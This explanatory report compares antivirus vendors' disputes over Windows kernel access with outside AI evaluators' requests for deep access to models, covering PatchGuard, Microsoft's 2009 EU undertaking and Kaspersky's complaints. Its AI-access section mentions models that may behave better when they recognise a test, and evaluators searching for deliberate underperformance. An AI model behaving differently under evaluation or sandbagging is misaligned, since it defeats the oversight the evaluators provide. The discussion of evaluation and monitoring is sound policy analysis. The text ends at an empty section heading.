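# Should Outside Safety Tools Get Privileged Access to the AI Platforms They Police?

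## Privileged access and why outside safety tools ask for it

Privileged access is deeper access to a computer system than ordinary customers or developers get. An antivirus company asks Microsoft for it so that part of its product can run inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour asks an AI developer for it so that testers can read a model's activations, the internal values the model computes while producing an answer. Microsoft and the AI developer are the platform owners, which means they control the system and can refuse. Security companies have fought Microsoft and Apple for years, sometimes with regulators on their side, over whether the law should ever take that choice away from platform owners. AI evaluators now make similar requests for access.

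The antivirus product and the testing organisation are both outside safety tools, meaning that they check or protect a platform but do not belong to its owner. "Tool" is a loose term for an organisation, but in both cases, what they are looking for may be in a part of the system that only the owner can open.

### Kernel, driver and API

Windows runs programs in two modes. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that ordinary applications run in user mode, where each has its own private memory and cannot alter another application's. If a word processor crashes, the rest of the machine keeps running. All code in kernel mode shares a single stretch of memory with the core of the operating system, so a faulty program there can overwrite Windows' own data. If a kernel-mode driver crashes, the whole machine crashes too.

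Companies other than Microsoft usually get code into the kernel by writing a driver. Drivers normally operate devices, and some, such as printer drivers, run in user mode instead of the kernel, according to Microsoft's *Types of windows drivers*. Kernel-mode drivers sit in layers, and a driver in a higher layer can filter the data that applications send before passing it down. Security companies want that position even though they have no device to operate. The alternative is an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. The platform owner decides in advance which requests an outsider can make through an API, whereas a kernel driver works under far fewer limits.

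In July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world, Microsoft published *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*. It explains why security companies, including Microsoft, accept the risk of working in the kernel. A major reason is that some malware loads while the computer is still starting up, before any user-mode application, and a kernel driver can load early enough to catch it. A driver also sees activity across the whole system, and Windows notifies it when a program tries to create a file or start a process, so the driver can block the attempt. An attacker who has gained administrator rights will want to switch the security product off, which is harder if the product runs partly in the kernel. Microsoft also acknowledges that drivers can be faster where network traffic is heavy. The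 drawback, according to Microsoft, is reduced resilience, because kernel code cannot fail and restart as a normal application does.

The security company Sophos describes five kernel drivers it uses in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (Watkiss, 2024). Two intercept file and process activity, two handle network traffic, and one starts early in the boot process. For some events, the main anti-malware driver suspends the program's action, requests a decision from a Sophos service, and then allows or blocks the action. For others, it only queues a record for the service to read later. With ransomware, a queued record can arrive after the files have been encrypted, which is too late to save them. Windows already had a tracing facility that reports events to security products, but Watkiss notes that it always reports asynchronously and omits some of the detail that protection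 requires.

In November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release of the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of user-mode APIs that gives security products another way to observe and block activity. The areas listed for the first release include files, processes and the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Not all security companies see this as a reason to leave the kernel. CrowdStrike plans to adopt the platform in early 2027 and describes it as a way to augment the kernel-level protection its customers already have.

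### What an AI evaluator asks for

For an AI model, which has no kernel, privileged access can mean access to its internals. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Its activations change with every question and exist only while the model is producing an answer. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. Customers often see only a summary of it, or none of it.

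Evaluators also ask to work with altered versions of the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses, can bring out behaviour that the developer's safety training has suppressed. A reduced-safeguard model, often called "helpful-only", has no misuse filters or refusal training. Evaluators want one because when a model refuses a question about dangerous pathogens, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered.

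Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, recently made such a request in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The paper asks developers for access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of models with reduced safeguards. It also asks for access parity, which means giving outsiders access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it. The request stems from a worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better, which would make their visible answers weaker evidence.

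Researchers usually sort these requests by depth of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access lets the evaluator see or adjust some of the model's internals, and white-box access extends this to all of them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) builds on this scheme with three access levels that also account for how much the developer discloses about the model and how much time the evaluator has.

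| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, chain of thought, reduced-safeguard versions, filters on or off | Minimal; at least 20 business days | Find obvious vulnerabilities and give basic assurance |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box access: fine-tuning on chosen data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses | Substantial; at least 20 business days | Measure capabilities more precisely, draw out suppressed behaviour, stress-test safeguards |
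| AL3 | Adds white-box access: full activations, custom training methods, direct access to the filters | Comprehensive; more than 20 business days | Search inside the model for hidden capabilities or deliberate underperformance, and check the developer's reported results |

AL1 covers more than "black-box" suggests, since it includes the chain of thought and the reduced-safeguard versions. Apollo Research's list so spans all three levels, with activations at the highest. The line between grey-box and white-box access is also less clear than it looks in the table. Charnock and colleagues count a view of some activations as grey-box access in their general taxonomy, but their levels grant activations only at AL3. A developer's promise of "grey-box access" therefore may or may not include activations.

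Publicly known access has lagged behind the scheme. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2 access, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

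Some of what an evaluator needs is outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to material such as training data, source code, logs and internal documents "outside-the-box" access. A developer's safeguards also depend on how its staff and systems work from day to day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluations have not included access to those live internal systems.

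### Evaluators and monitors

Unlike an evaluator, which tests a model for a limited time and reports what it finds, a monitor watches a system continuously while people use it and may block what it does. Antivirus software is a monitor, and AI products now have monitors too. Microsoft offers one in public preview as part of Defender, its security product. It inspects a user's instructions to an AI agent on a Windows computer, the agent's calls to other software and the responses to those calls, and can stop a risky action before it runs.

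Other parties want deep access to AI models for different reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes independent evaluators from governments, which claim a right to see and assess a model, and from cybersecurity defenders, who want to use it in their own work. The defenders are closer to customers than to outside safety tools, because they want the model's help rather than to check it.

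The power to read is also distinct from the power to change or block. An evaluator who records a model's activations only reads. Fine-tuning changes the model, and so does using what Apollo Research calls a steerable endpoint, which lets the evaluator alter the model's internal state so that it treats a test as real use. Those changes normally stay inside the test, but a monitor that can block acts on a live system with real users. When Sophos's driver suspends a program until it receives a decision, a mistaken block stops legitimate work, and a missing decision could leave the program hanging.

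### Why competition law enters

Microsoft makes both Windows and Defender, which competes with products like Sophos's. To register as an antivirus product, and so switch off Defender on a customer's machine, a security company must supply the early-starting driver that Windows requires. Microsoft therefore sets the terms on which rivals may replace its own product. Positions like this interest competition authorities. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position, and the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* describes one kind of abuse as behaviour that excludes competitors from the market. A dominant platform owner that sells a safety product can exclude rivals without making its own product better or cheaper, by withholding an interface they need, delivering it late, or keeping a better one for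 itself. Such concerns lay behind the interoperability undertaking that Microsoft gave the Commission in 2009.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), whether a dominant company must share something it has built depends largely on whom it built it for. If the company developed it solely for its own use, refusing to share it is normally an abuse only when a rival cannot compete without it and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that rival. The bar is lower if the company developed it for outsiders to use and then shuts one of them out. In either case, the company can defend itself by showing that access would compromise the security or integrity of its product, but it bears the burden of proof, and vague or theoretical claims are not enough.

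All of this applies only to dominant companies. *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below a market share of 40%. That could matter for AI, where several large developers sell rival models. The strict test also typically concerns a company that competes with the platform owner, and an evaluator that only tests models and reports on them may not compete with anyone.

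### Four matters to weigh

Disputes over privileged access, whether to Windows or to an AI model, repeatedly raise four issues. The first is what the access reveals. Deep access is worthwhile only if it shows something that shallower access would miss, such as malware that loads before any application, or a dangerous capability that ordinary questions fail to bring out. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with too little time or context can also overstate a danger.

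Someone also has to control the platform, which includes deciding which version of a model an evaluator receives, when an interface changes, and what would cause a tool to lose its access. For AI models, the developer mostly makes these decisions, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access as dependent on developers' discretion. A rule that mandates access moves some of these decisions to a regulator or a court, but the owner still has to keep the product working.

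The European Commission allows a dominant company to ask for a fair and proportionate contribution towards the cost of building an interface that an outsider has requested. An accident that comes through the interface is a separate cost, which could fall on the tool's maker, the platform owner, or the customers whose machines have stopped.

Finally, access creates new dangers. Kernel drivers can terminate any process, including a protected security process, and Watkiss notes that malware campaigns commonly use them to do this. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use a model with reduced safeguards for a cyberattack, and that an honest one working for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's secrets to another. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), which drew on 39 experts, including some from AI developers, examined how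 far such risks differ between types of access.

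## Windows Vista and the 2009 EU undertaking

In 2005, Microsoft began shipping 64-bit versions of Windows with Kernel Patch Protection, better known as PatchGuard, which shuts the computer down if it detects that outside code has altered the kernel. The feature caused little public argument until autumn 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista, when the market leaders in security software, Symantec and McAfee, accused Microsoft of locking them out. The European Commission took up their concerns, and Microsoft promised new interfaces. In 2009, Microsoft gave a written undertaking about the interfaces its own security products use.

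### What PatchGuard blocked

When a program asks Windows to start a process, the kernel looks up the address of the right routine in a list called the system service table and runs whatever code is there. A driver could overwrite the entry with the address of its own routine. Every later request would then go through the driver, which could inspect it, refuse it or pass it on. Microsoft's *Kernel patch protection* calls this kernel patching. Microsoft never supported the technique, but Mark Russinovich, who later joined the company, used it for a monitoring tool as early as 1996, according to Seltzer's *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat* (2006), a trade-press column. Security companies patched the kernel to stop malicious programs from starting, while malware authors did it to hide their programs from the rest of the system, including the antivirus product.

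PatchGuard checks the service table, two other tables that the processor relies on and, on some machines, the kernel's own code. If it finds a change, it deliberately crashes the machine. Microsoft exempted no company and provided no off switch, although attaching a kernel debugger disables the check.

Security companies could still load drivers into the kernel and use the interfaces that Microsoft had documented. Field's *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* listed some of them: one for inspecting network traffic, one for file activity and one for changes to the registry. Field was an architect working on Windows kernel security, so he had an interest in defending the design, but Seltzer also pointed out that a driver could still watch processes start and even rewrite a program's code before it ran. However, a driver could no longer change the running kernel.

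That did break some products. For *What PatchGuard Really Breaks* (2006), Seltzer spoke to Microsoft and several affected companies and concluded that only host intrusion prevention systems broke. These tools watch programs as they run and block dangerous actions, such as tampering with another process. They need to see how programs create processes and move things around in memory, and in 2006 Windows offered no documented way to monitor the most important of those events. Firewalls and conventional antivirus scanning were unaffected. Microsoft had left PatchGuard out of 32-bit versions of Windows, largely because existing security products depended on patching them. Few people ran 64-bit Windows on a desktop at the time.

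### The complaint from Symantec and McAfee

McAfee bought a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, and its chief executive, George Samenuk, wrote an open letter to the world's computer users, which Softpedia's *Dear computer users around the world* (2006) reproduced in full. Samenuk wrote that Microsoft had shut security companies out of the kernel for the first time, and that their products had needed full access to see threats and respond to them. He argued that if Microsoft controlled both the operating system and its protection, one failure would expose 97% of the world's desktops. He also argued that independent companies did not have the conflicts of interest that come with owning an operating system. Samenuk said that hackers had already broken into the kernel despite the restrictions.

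The letter left out that the change affected only 64-bit Windows. Seltzer called it dishonest, asked McAfee whether it would issue a correction, and got no answer. But the concerns about a single point of failure and a conflict of interest don't depend on that omission. Microsoft had just started selling its own security service, Windows Live OneCare. iTnews' *Sophos, eEye in favor of Microsoft's PatchGuard* reported that Symantec and McAfee saw PatchGuard as an obstacle Microsoft put up for rivals as it entered their market.

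Symantec had a more specific demand. It wanted the same access to the platform that Microsoft's own developers had. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Competitors bicker over Vista's security features*, a senior Symantec engineer explained that the company's products sometimes relied on methods Microsoft had never documented, which PatchGuard blocked. Symantec proposed a set of APIs through which certified companies could install code that bypassed PatchGuard, eWeek's *Microsoft Caves on Vista Security* reported.

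McAfee argued that patching the kernel directly was the quickest way to get a fix to customers, in part because information from Microsoft could be slow to arrive, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *McAfee Claims Foul on Vista Security Code* (2006). One vendor told Seltzer that a threat would someday appear that security products could stop only by patching the kernel, and that customers would stay exposed for months while vendors waited for Microsoft to write a new API. Seltzer thought this was the best argument against PatchGuard he had heard, but he rejected it because it meant keeping the whole platform less secure in case such a threat appeared.

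### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft based its case mainly on stability and security, and less on performance. It tests the kernel extensively before each release, but those tests are of little use once another company has replaced part of the code. Microsoft said its crash reports showed that software that patched the kernel, malicious or not, often crashed machines. It gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell how many of those crashes came from security products rather than malware.

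Companies had asked Microsoft to let "known good" vendors keep patching while blocking everyone else. Field replied that Windows had no reliable way to tell good software from bad, and that a malware author could bundle a trusted product with an attack to get through. Microsoft also objected that, even if identification worked perfectly, a trusted company's patch could still crash the kernel, and each exempted product would give attackers one more piece of software to exploit.

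Field wrote that PatchGuard applied to Microsoft's products as it did to everyone else's, and that Microsoft's security products had only the interfaces available to any vendor. This only partly answers Symantec, which had asked for parity with Microsoft's developers, while Microsoft was offering parity with its security products. The people who write the Windows kernel can change it, which Seltzer dismissed as "just the way it is". But even with identical interfaces, a Microsoft security team that needs a new kernel function has the advantage of being able to ask colleagues in the same company to build one.

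### The security companies that sided with Microsoft

Some rivals publicly supported Microsoft, including Kaspersky and then, in October 2006, Sophos, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft in multiple security rows* (2006). The American company eEye also defended PatchGuard. Richard Jacobs, Sophos's chief technology officer, suggested that Symantec and McAfee were struggling because they had not written their products with 64-bit Vista in mind. In remarks quoted in CRN's *Sophos Takes Microsoft's Side In Vista PatchGuard Spat*, Jacobs said Sophos caught bad behaviour mainly by analysing code before it ran, so it had less need to intercept running programs.

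This is evidence that a company could build a competitive product without patching the kernel. It is weaker evidence that nobody needed to, since Sophos stood to gain if its larger rivals had to rebuild their products. Sophos's support was also conditional. In a statement that polonus reposted to a forum for Avast users (*Vista problems self-sought*), Sophos said PatchGuard was not anti-competitive in itself, provided Microsoft kept its promise to give outside security companies the same level of kernel support. That position was much closer to Symantec's than the public quarrel suggested.

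Another company, Authentium, announced that it had found a way round PatchGuard so that its products could keep working. Seltzer thought a vendor would be insane to ship such a workaround, because customers' machines would crash as soon as Microsoft blocked it.

### The European Commission's part

The Commission never ruled on PatchGuard. At the beginning of October 2006, neither McAfee nor Symantec had filed a formal complaint, and the Commission had taken no formal action, according to a press report quoted in *McAfee, Symantec Think Vista Unfair* (2006). Instead, the Commission gave Microsoft guidance. According to Microsoft's general counsel in *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript* (2006), Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, raised five concerns about Vista in March. By his account, her officials sent 79 questions in July, Microsoft answered them in August, and the Commission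 advised changes in three further areas, including security, in September.

Microsoft had reason to listen to the Commission, which had fined it €497 million in 2004 in a case that partly concerned the bundling of Windows Media Player with Windows. Commission spokesman Jonathan Todd saw similarities with the security features in Vista, but said in Computerwoche's *Microsoft, EU tangle over Vista security* that a computer without a media player is "not the end of the world", whereas one without security is in deep trouble. The Commission wanted rivals to be able to compete, but it did not want to stop Microsoft from making Vista safer.

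On 13 October 2006, Smith announced that Microsoft had made every change the Commission advised. PatchGuard would stay, and Microsoft would add new kernel-level APIs for security companies. It would make the changes worldwide and keep them however the EU courts ruled on its pending appeal against the 2004 decision.

Microsoft also settled a smaller dispute over Windows Security Center, the part of Windows that warns users when, for example, their firewall is off. Rivals had their own consoles and did not want Windows sending the same warnings. Under the settlement, a rival's console signals to Windows which alerts it will handle, and Windows stops sending those. If the user later removes the console, or it stops sending alerts, Windows resumes them. This fallback addressed Microsoft's concern that users might get no warning at all, while still letting rivals use their own consoles.

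The Commission declined to approve any of this in advance. Its statement, printed in *Vista on Track*, left Microsoft responsible for ensuring that Vista complied with competition law. The Commission's guidance clearly influenced Microsoft, but no 2006 decision or judgment establishes that security companies had a right to kernel access, or that PatchGuard would have been unlawful without the new APIs.

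### The new APIs

Days after the announcement, McAfee complained that Microsoft had sent documents about Security Center but none about PatchGuard, and that waiting for a service pack was unacceptable. Microsoft published draft APIs in December, after taking feedback from 26 security companies. The drafts covered four areas, including protecting security software from tampering, controlling how programs use memory, and intervening when Windows loads a program's code. Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs* reported that Microsoft had also published its criteria for judging requests for further APIs.

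Microsoft still refused to let anyone modify the kernel. "Our definition of access to the kernel is access through documented supported APIs," said Ben Fathi, the vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows. Roger Kay, an industry analyst, thought Microsoft had negotiated skilfully by asking the vendors what they needed and supplying that instead of what they had requested.

The final APIs were due with Vista's first service pack, which Microsoft expected in mid-2007 but released in early 2008, about a year after Vista went on general sale and longer still after PatchGuard first appeared. Symantec told Seltzer that it had been quietly asking for something similar all that time. Seltzer, who mostly took Microsoft's side, agreed that the company should have foreseen the problem, and guessed that it hadn't got round to it. There is little public evidence that Microsoft acted out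 of malice, but a rival waiting for an interface loses the same sales either way.

### What the 2009 undertaking requires

The Vista promises settled one dispute but did not create a standing rule for any future interface that Microsoft's security products might use. That rule came from a broader EU case. The Commission's 2004 decision had also found that Microsoft broke competition law by refusing to supply information that rivals needed to make their products work with Windows. After the EU's Court of First Instance largely upheld that decision in 2007, the Commission opened a new investigation into interoperability, and Microsoft offered an undertaking to address the Commission's concerns.

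Microsoft published a first draft of the undertaking in July 2009. Security companies were among those who commented, and by October Microsoft had added a promise to disclose certain interfaces that its own security products used, according to its general counsel (Smith, 2009). The promise is in paragraph 42 of the final text, which Microsoft (2009) issued on 16 December as a *Public Undertaking*.

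Paragraph 2 of the undertaking, the guiding principle, requires Microsoft to ensure that other companies' software can work with products such as Windows "on an equal footing" with Microsoft's own, using the same "Interoperability Information". The definition of that term is narrow. It covers communication protocols, file formats and the way Microsoft implements certain document standards, but not APIs, so paragraph 2 does not create a general right to equal access. It still matters to security companies because paragraph 3 makes the guiding principles an aid to interpreting the rest of the undertaking, and paragraph 4 forbids Microsoft to circumvent them.

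Paragraph 42 requires Microsoft to document the Windows APIs that its own security products call, on both personal computers and servers, and to make them available for other companies' security products to use. Microsoft normally does this on its public developer site. If open publication would create security risks, it must instead give security vendors access under a royalty-free licence, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

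The definitions fill in the rest:

- The Microsoft products that count are Security Essentials, Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010 and their successors. Defender, which replaced Security Essentials in Windows 8, looks like a successor, although the undertaking does not define the word.
- "API" includes callback interfaces, which carry the notifications that security drivers rely on.
- Microsoft must act in a "timely manner", which means once it has given outsiders a first reasonably stable test version of the relevant Windows release. Rivals should therefore see a new interface before the public gets it.

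Paragraph 42 makes a limited form of access parity a legal rule. It entitles rivals to an API inside the kernel only if Microsoft's own antivirus product calls that API, so if Microsoft's product works entirely outside the kernel, it gives them no right to kernel access. PatchGuard would have been compatible with the rule, provided that Microsoft's security products actually obeyed the same restrictions as everyone else's.

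The undertaking also does not require Microsoft to keep any API. Suppose Microsoft's antivirus product calls interface A to detect that a program is opening a file, and interface B to stop a process from starting. Microsoft must document both and let rivals use both. If publishing the details of B would help attackers, Microsoft can keep them off the public site, but it must still license B to security vendors royalty-free.

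Then Microsoft rewrites its product so that it no longer calls B. Rivals are still entitled to A but not to B, because paragraph 42 covers only the APIs that Microsoft's security products currently call. Microsoft could stop documenting B, change it or remove it from the next version of Windows, even if a rival's product can't work without it. If Microsoft has replaced B with a new interface, C, rivals are entitled to C, but they have to rebuild their products around it on a timetable that Microsoft largely sets.

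If the older version of Microsoft's product is still in use on older versions of Windows and calls B, the duty presumably continues there. The case is harder if Microsoft moves B's work into Windows itself, so that its antivirus product benefits without calling anything. Taken literally, paragraph 42 would no longer apply. A rival could reasonably argue that this is the kind of circumvention paragraph 4 prohibits, but the text doesn't settle the point. General competition law, which is stricter on a dominant company that withdraws what it built for outsiders, might also help the rival.

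A platform owner can therefore comply with a parity rule by giving up a form of access itself. Outsiders then have no grounds to object under the rule, even if they used that access better than the owner did. Apollo Research's request for access parity has a similar limit. If the developer's staff never examine a model's activations, parity alone would not entitle an outsider to do so.

### Legal force and duration

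On the day Microsoft published the undertaking, the Commission adopted a separate decision that is easy to confuse with it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) concerned Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows, after a complaint from the Norwegian browser company Opera. It has a different case number and does not deal with security software. The Commission's announcement, which SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* (2009) reproduced, described the undertaking as "informal vis-à-vis the Commission".

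| | Browser-choice commitments | Interoperability undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Internet Explorer and rival browsers | Protocols, file formats, standards and some APIs, including those that Microsoft's security products call |
| Status | Binding under Article 9 of the EU's competition procedure regulation | A public promise that the Commission welcomed but did not make binding |
| If Microsoft breaks it | The Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover without proving an abuse | Companies can enforce the associated agreements; the Commission would need an ordinary competition case |
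| Duration | Five years for the screen offering a choice of browsers | At least ten years, then until Microsoft ends it with a year's notice |

The undertaking was therefore voluntary in its legal form. Calling it an agreement with the Commission is imprecise, and calling it an order is wrong. Microsoft gave it without admitting any breach of the law, but did so under pressure from an open investigation. The Commission said that it would monitor the undertaking's effect on the market and take this into account in that investigation.

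Microsoft's rivals were supposed to do most of the enforcement. Microsoft offered them a standard warranty agreement, which The Register's *EC forces interop promise out of Microsoft* described as the basis for a civil case that would spare everyone another ten-year legal battle. This arrangement works better for protocols and file formats than for security APIs. The undertaking promises warranties for Interoperability Information, along with access to the tests and tools Microsoft uses to check its own products. Paragraph 42, on security APIs, mentions neither, and the only agreement it provides for is the licence for an API too sensitive to publish. A security company that found an ordinary API undocumented may have had no contract to sue under, and might have had to ask the Commission or a court to find an abuse of dominance instead.

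The undertaking took effect on 16 December 2009, and Microsoft could not end it for at least ten years. It did not expire automatically after that, so whether it applied in 2024 depends on whether Microsoft had given notice. TechRadar's *Microsoft blames EU rules for its inability to lock down Windows* reported that, after the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, a Microsoft spokesperson cited the 2009 agreement as a reason why the company could not lock down Windows further. This suggests that Microsoft had not given notice, since it would be unlikely to cite a promise it had already withdrawn. If the undertaking was still in force, Microsoft could still end it with a year's notice.

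### The American exception for security systems

The United States had dealt with a similar problem earlier, and gave Microsoft more room to refuse. Its antitrust case against the company led to a 2002 court judgment, later amended, which a three-person technical committee helped to enforce. Section III.D of the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) required Microsoft to disclose the APIs that its "middleware", such as Internet Explorer, Windows Media Player and Outlook Express, used to work with Windows. The definition of middleware could cover some later products but did not name security software, so the judgment never clearly entitled antivirus companies to the same access as Microsoft's own security products.

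Section III.J limited what the other sections required. Microsoft did not have to disclose parts of an API, its documentation or a communication protocol if doing so would compromise the security of particular installations of certain systems, including those for antivirus, encryption, authentication and anti-piracy. The judgment gave keys and authorisation tokens as examples of what Microsoft could withhold. The exemption covered only the parts whose disclosure would compromise security, not everything related to antivirus software, although "a particular installation or group of installations" leaves room for argument about how widespread the damage had to be.

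If interface B fell under both regimes, the US judgment would let Microsoft keep the dangerous part of B to itself. The EU undertaking would still require Microsoft to share all of B with rivals, though the danger would mean licensing it instead of publishing it openly.

The US judgment also let Microsoft choose its licensees with some care. Before licensing an API or protocol related to antivirus technology, or to the other protected systems, Microsoft could require that the applicant:

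- had no history of software counterfeiting, piracy or wilful infringement of intellectual property;
- had a reasonable business need for the API, for a product it was planning or already selling;
- met reasonable, objective standards, set by Microsoft, showing that the business was genuine and viable; and
- submitted its program, at its own expense, to testing by a third party that Microsoft had approved.

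The testing had to check the program against Microsoft's specifications for using the API, and those specifications had to relate to the proper operation and integrity of the systems concerned. But Microsoft wrote the specifications and approved the tester, which gave it considerable power over companies that might be its competitors.

Paragraph 42 has no equivalent list. Microsoft could perhaps have put similar conditions into a licence for a sensitive API, as long as they were fair and applied equally to everyone. For an API on the public developer site, the undertaking doesn't provide for vetting the company that uses it or testing that company's product.

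## Kaspersky's access complaints and the US ban

Kaspersky, the Moscow-based antivirus company that had backed Microsoft over PatchGuard, later complained to competition authorities about how Microsoft and Apple treated it as a competitor on their platforms. It got most of what it wanted from Microsoft and won a ruling against Apple in Russia. The US government removed Kaspersky's products from federal computers in 2017 and banned their sale nationwide in 2024, out of concern that the Russian government could give the company orders.

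### The complaint about Windows 10

In *That's It. I've Had Enough!* (November 2016), the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, accused Microsoft of using Windows 10 to push customers towards Defender. He complained, among other things, that security companies had too little time to test their products on the finished version of Windows before each release. Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS) opened a case, and its *Work done* reported that Microsoft had cut this period from two months to six calendar days. If a product wasn't ready, Windows could switch it off during the upgrade and turn on Defender, so a shorter testing period could move customers from rival products to Microsoft's.

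Eugene Kaspersky also objected to how Windows treated customers who already had another antivirus. Windows showed them a prominent prompt to turn on Defender and disclosed only in small print that doing so would switch off their existing antivirus. When a licence expired, the antivirus company could not show its own warning for the first three days, when many customers renew, and had to rely on a Windows notification that few people read.

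He asked for three remedies: finished versions of Windows in good time, a clear warning before an upgrade disabled incompatible software, and the user's explicit consent before Defender turned on. None involved deeper access to the kernel. The 2009 undertaking, which covers the APIs that Microsoft's security products call, would have helped little with deadlines and notifications. In Kaspersky's later post, *Antitrust*, the company conceded that Microsoft applied the same compatibility criteria to every antivirus product. Rivals can lose customers because of deadlines and default settings even when they have the same interfaces and face the same criteria as the platform owner's product.

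On 6 June 2017, Kaspersky took the dispute to the European Commission and the German Federal Cartel Office (Kaspersky, 2017). It also said that users could not fully disable or remove Defender.

Microsoft defended itself in *Partnering with the AV ecosystem to protect our Windows 10 customers*. It had promised that every Windows 10 machine would always have protection, so it turned on Defender when another product lapsed. Security companies could test early versions for months, and about 95% of Windows 10 PCs had an antivirus product that already worked with the April 2017 update. Microsoft acknowledged that, for the few products that did not, it had temporarily disabled parts of the software and prompted customers to install a new version afterwards. Kaspersky had already pointed out in its European complaint that the finished version of Windows could differ significantly from the early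 ones. It is also hard to tell from the 95% figure how much vendors had to rush to reach it.

### What Microsoft changed

On 13 June 2017, FAS sent Microsoft two warnings and gave it a month to comply. According to FAS Russia's *FAS warned “Microsoft” not to create discriminatory conditions* (2017), the authority objected to the limits on renewal notices and to Windows switching off other antivirus products without users' clear consent. It also counted ten ways Windows encouraged people to give up those products for Defender.

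Microsoft announced its changes on 9 August, in *Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks to partner feedback* (2017). It would:

- work through compatibility problems with a security company before offering an update to customers who used its product;
- give security companies longer with the finished version, although it did not say how much longer;
- let them show their own renewal notices before and after a licence expired; and
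- replace its own brief expiry message with one that stayed on screen until the user renewed or chose another product, which could be Defender.

Kaspersky declared itself "absolutely satisfied", and Fortune (2017) reported that the company withdrew the European and German complaints on 10 August. FAS Russia closed its case five days later without a penalty, according to its *“Microsoft” restored equal conditions for vendors of antivirus products* (2017). By then, Microsoft had also removed videos in which its representatives urged users to drop other companies' antivirus software.

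Kaspersky had gained time and a way to reach its customers, but Microsoft's list did not include an option to remove Defender. As with Vista, the complaint led Microsoft to change its practices without a ruling that it had broken the law, as FAS had found only "signs" of a violation.

### Parental controls on the iPhone

In autumn 2018, Apple released iOS 12 with Screen Time, its own tool for limiting how people use their phones. Other companies already sold parental-control apps, including Kaspersky Safe Kids. An ordinary iPhone app cannot block other apps, so some of these products used functions that Apple had built mainly for organisations. These included mobile device management (MDM), which lets an employer control the phones it issues to staff, and configuration profiles, which are files of settings and restrictions that the phone enforces.

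According to Kaspersky (2019), Apple told the company that Safe Kids broke a paragraph of the App Store guidelines. To stay in the store, Kaspersky removed configuration profiles from the app. In its complaint to FAS on 19 March 2019, the company said that without them Safe Kids could no longer block other apps or the Safari browser (Kaspersky, 2019).

Other developers had similar trouble. Apple had removed or restricted 11 of the 17 most downloaded parental control apps, according to an analysis by *The New York Times* and the data firm Sensor Tower, reported in Kidscreen's *Apple cracks down on parental control apps* (2019). Apple replied in *The facts about parental control apps* (2019) that several of these apps had put users' privacy and security at risk by using MDM. App makers could use MDM to obtain a child's location, email accounts and browsing history, Apple warned, as quoted in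 IAPP's *Apple removes some parental control apps over privacy concerns*. Apple denied that competition played any part in its decision and had given developers 30 days to fix their apps, according to Reisinger's *Apple’s Crackdown on Parental Control Apps* (2019).

The risk was real, since a careless or dishonest app maker could have learned a great deal about a child. But in June 2019, Apple's *Updates to the App Store Review Guidelines* (2019) allowed MDM for parental controls "in limited cases" and barred those apps from selling or disclosing data. Developers had to request permission, which Apple would reconsider every year, according to *Submitting a Capability Request for Apps Using MDM* (2019). These rules make it hard to argue that Apple could protect children only by removing the apps.

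FAS ruled against Apple on 10 August 2020. It defined the market as app distribution on iOS and put Apple's share at 100%, because the App Store was the only legal source of iOS apps (FAS Russia, *FAS found Apple abusing its dominant position in the mobile apps market*, 2020). It found that Screen Time used iOS capabilities that Apple withheld from other developers. It also objected to Apple's right to reject an app that met all of Apple's rules.

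FAS Russia's *Ruling and remedies on the case No.110110-242019 against Apple Inc* (2020) gave Apple until 30 November to give up that right and let parental-control apps keep their important functions. Neither announcement discussed Apple's privacy argument, so it is unclear how FAS weighed the functions parents wanted against the data those functions exposed.

On 26 April 2021, FAS Russia (2021) fined Apple 906,299,392.16 roubles, a little over $12 million. The remedies were on hold while Apple appealed. MacDailyNews' *Russia fines Apple $12 million for alleged App Store market abuse* (2021) reported that Apple "respectfully disagreed" with the ruling and said it had worked with Kaspersky to bring the app within its rules. FAS Russia's *APPEAL UPHELD 906 MILLION RUB FINE IMPOSED BY FAS AGAINST APPLE* reported that a court of first instance and then an appeal court sided with the authority.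 The EU later imposed its own duties on Apple to share iOS functions, without the national connection that might lead one to discount a Russian authority's decision in favour of a Russian company.

### The US measures of 2017 and 2024

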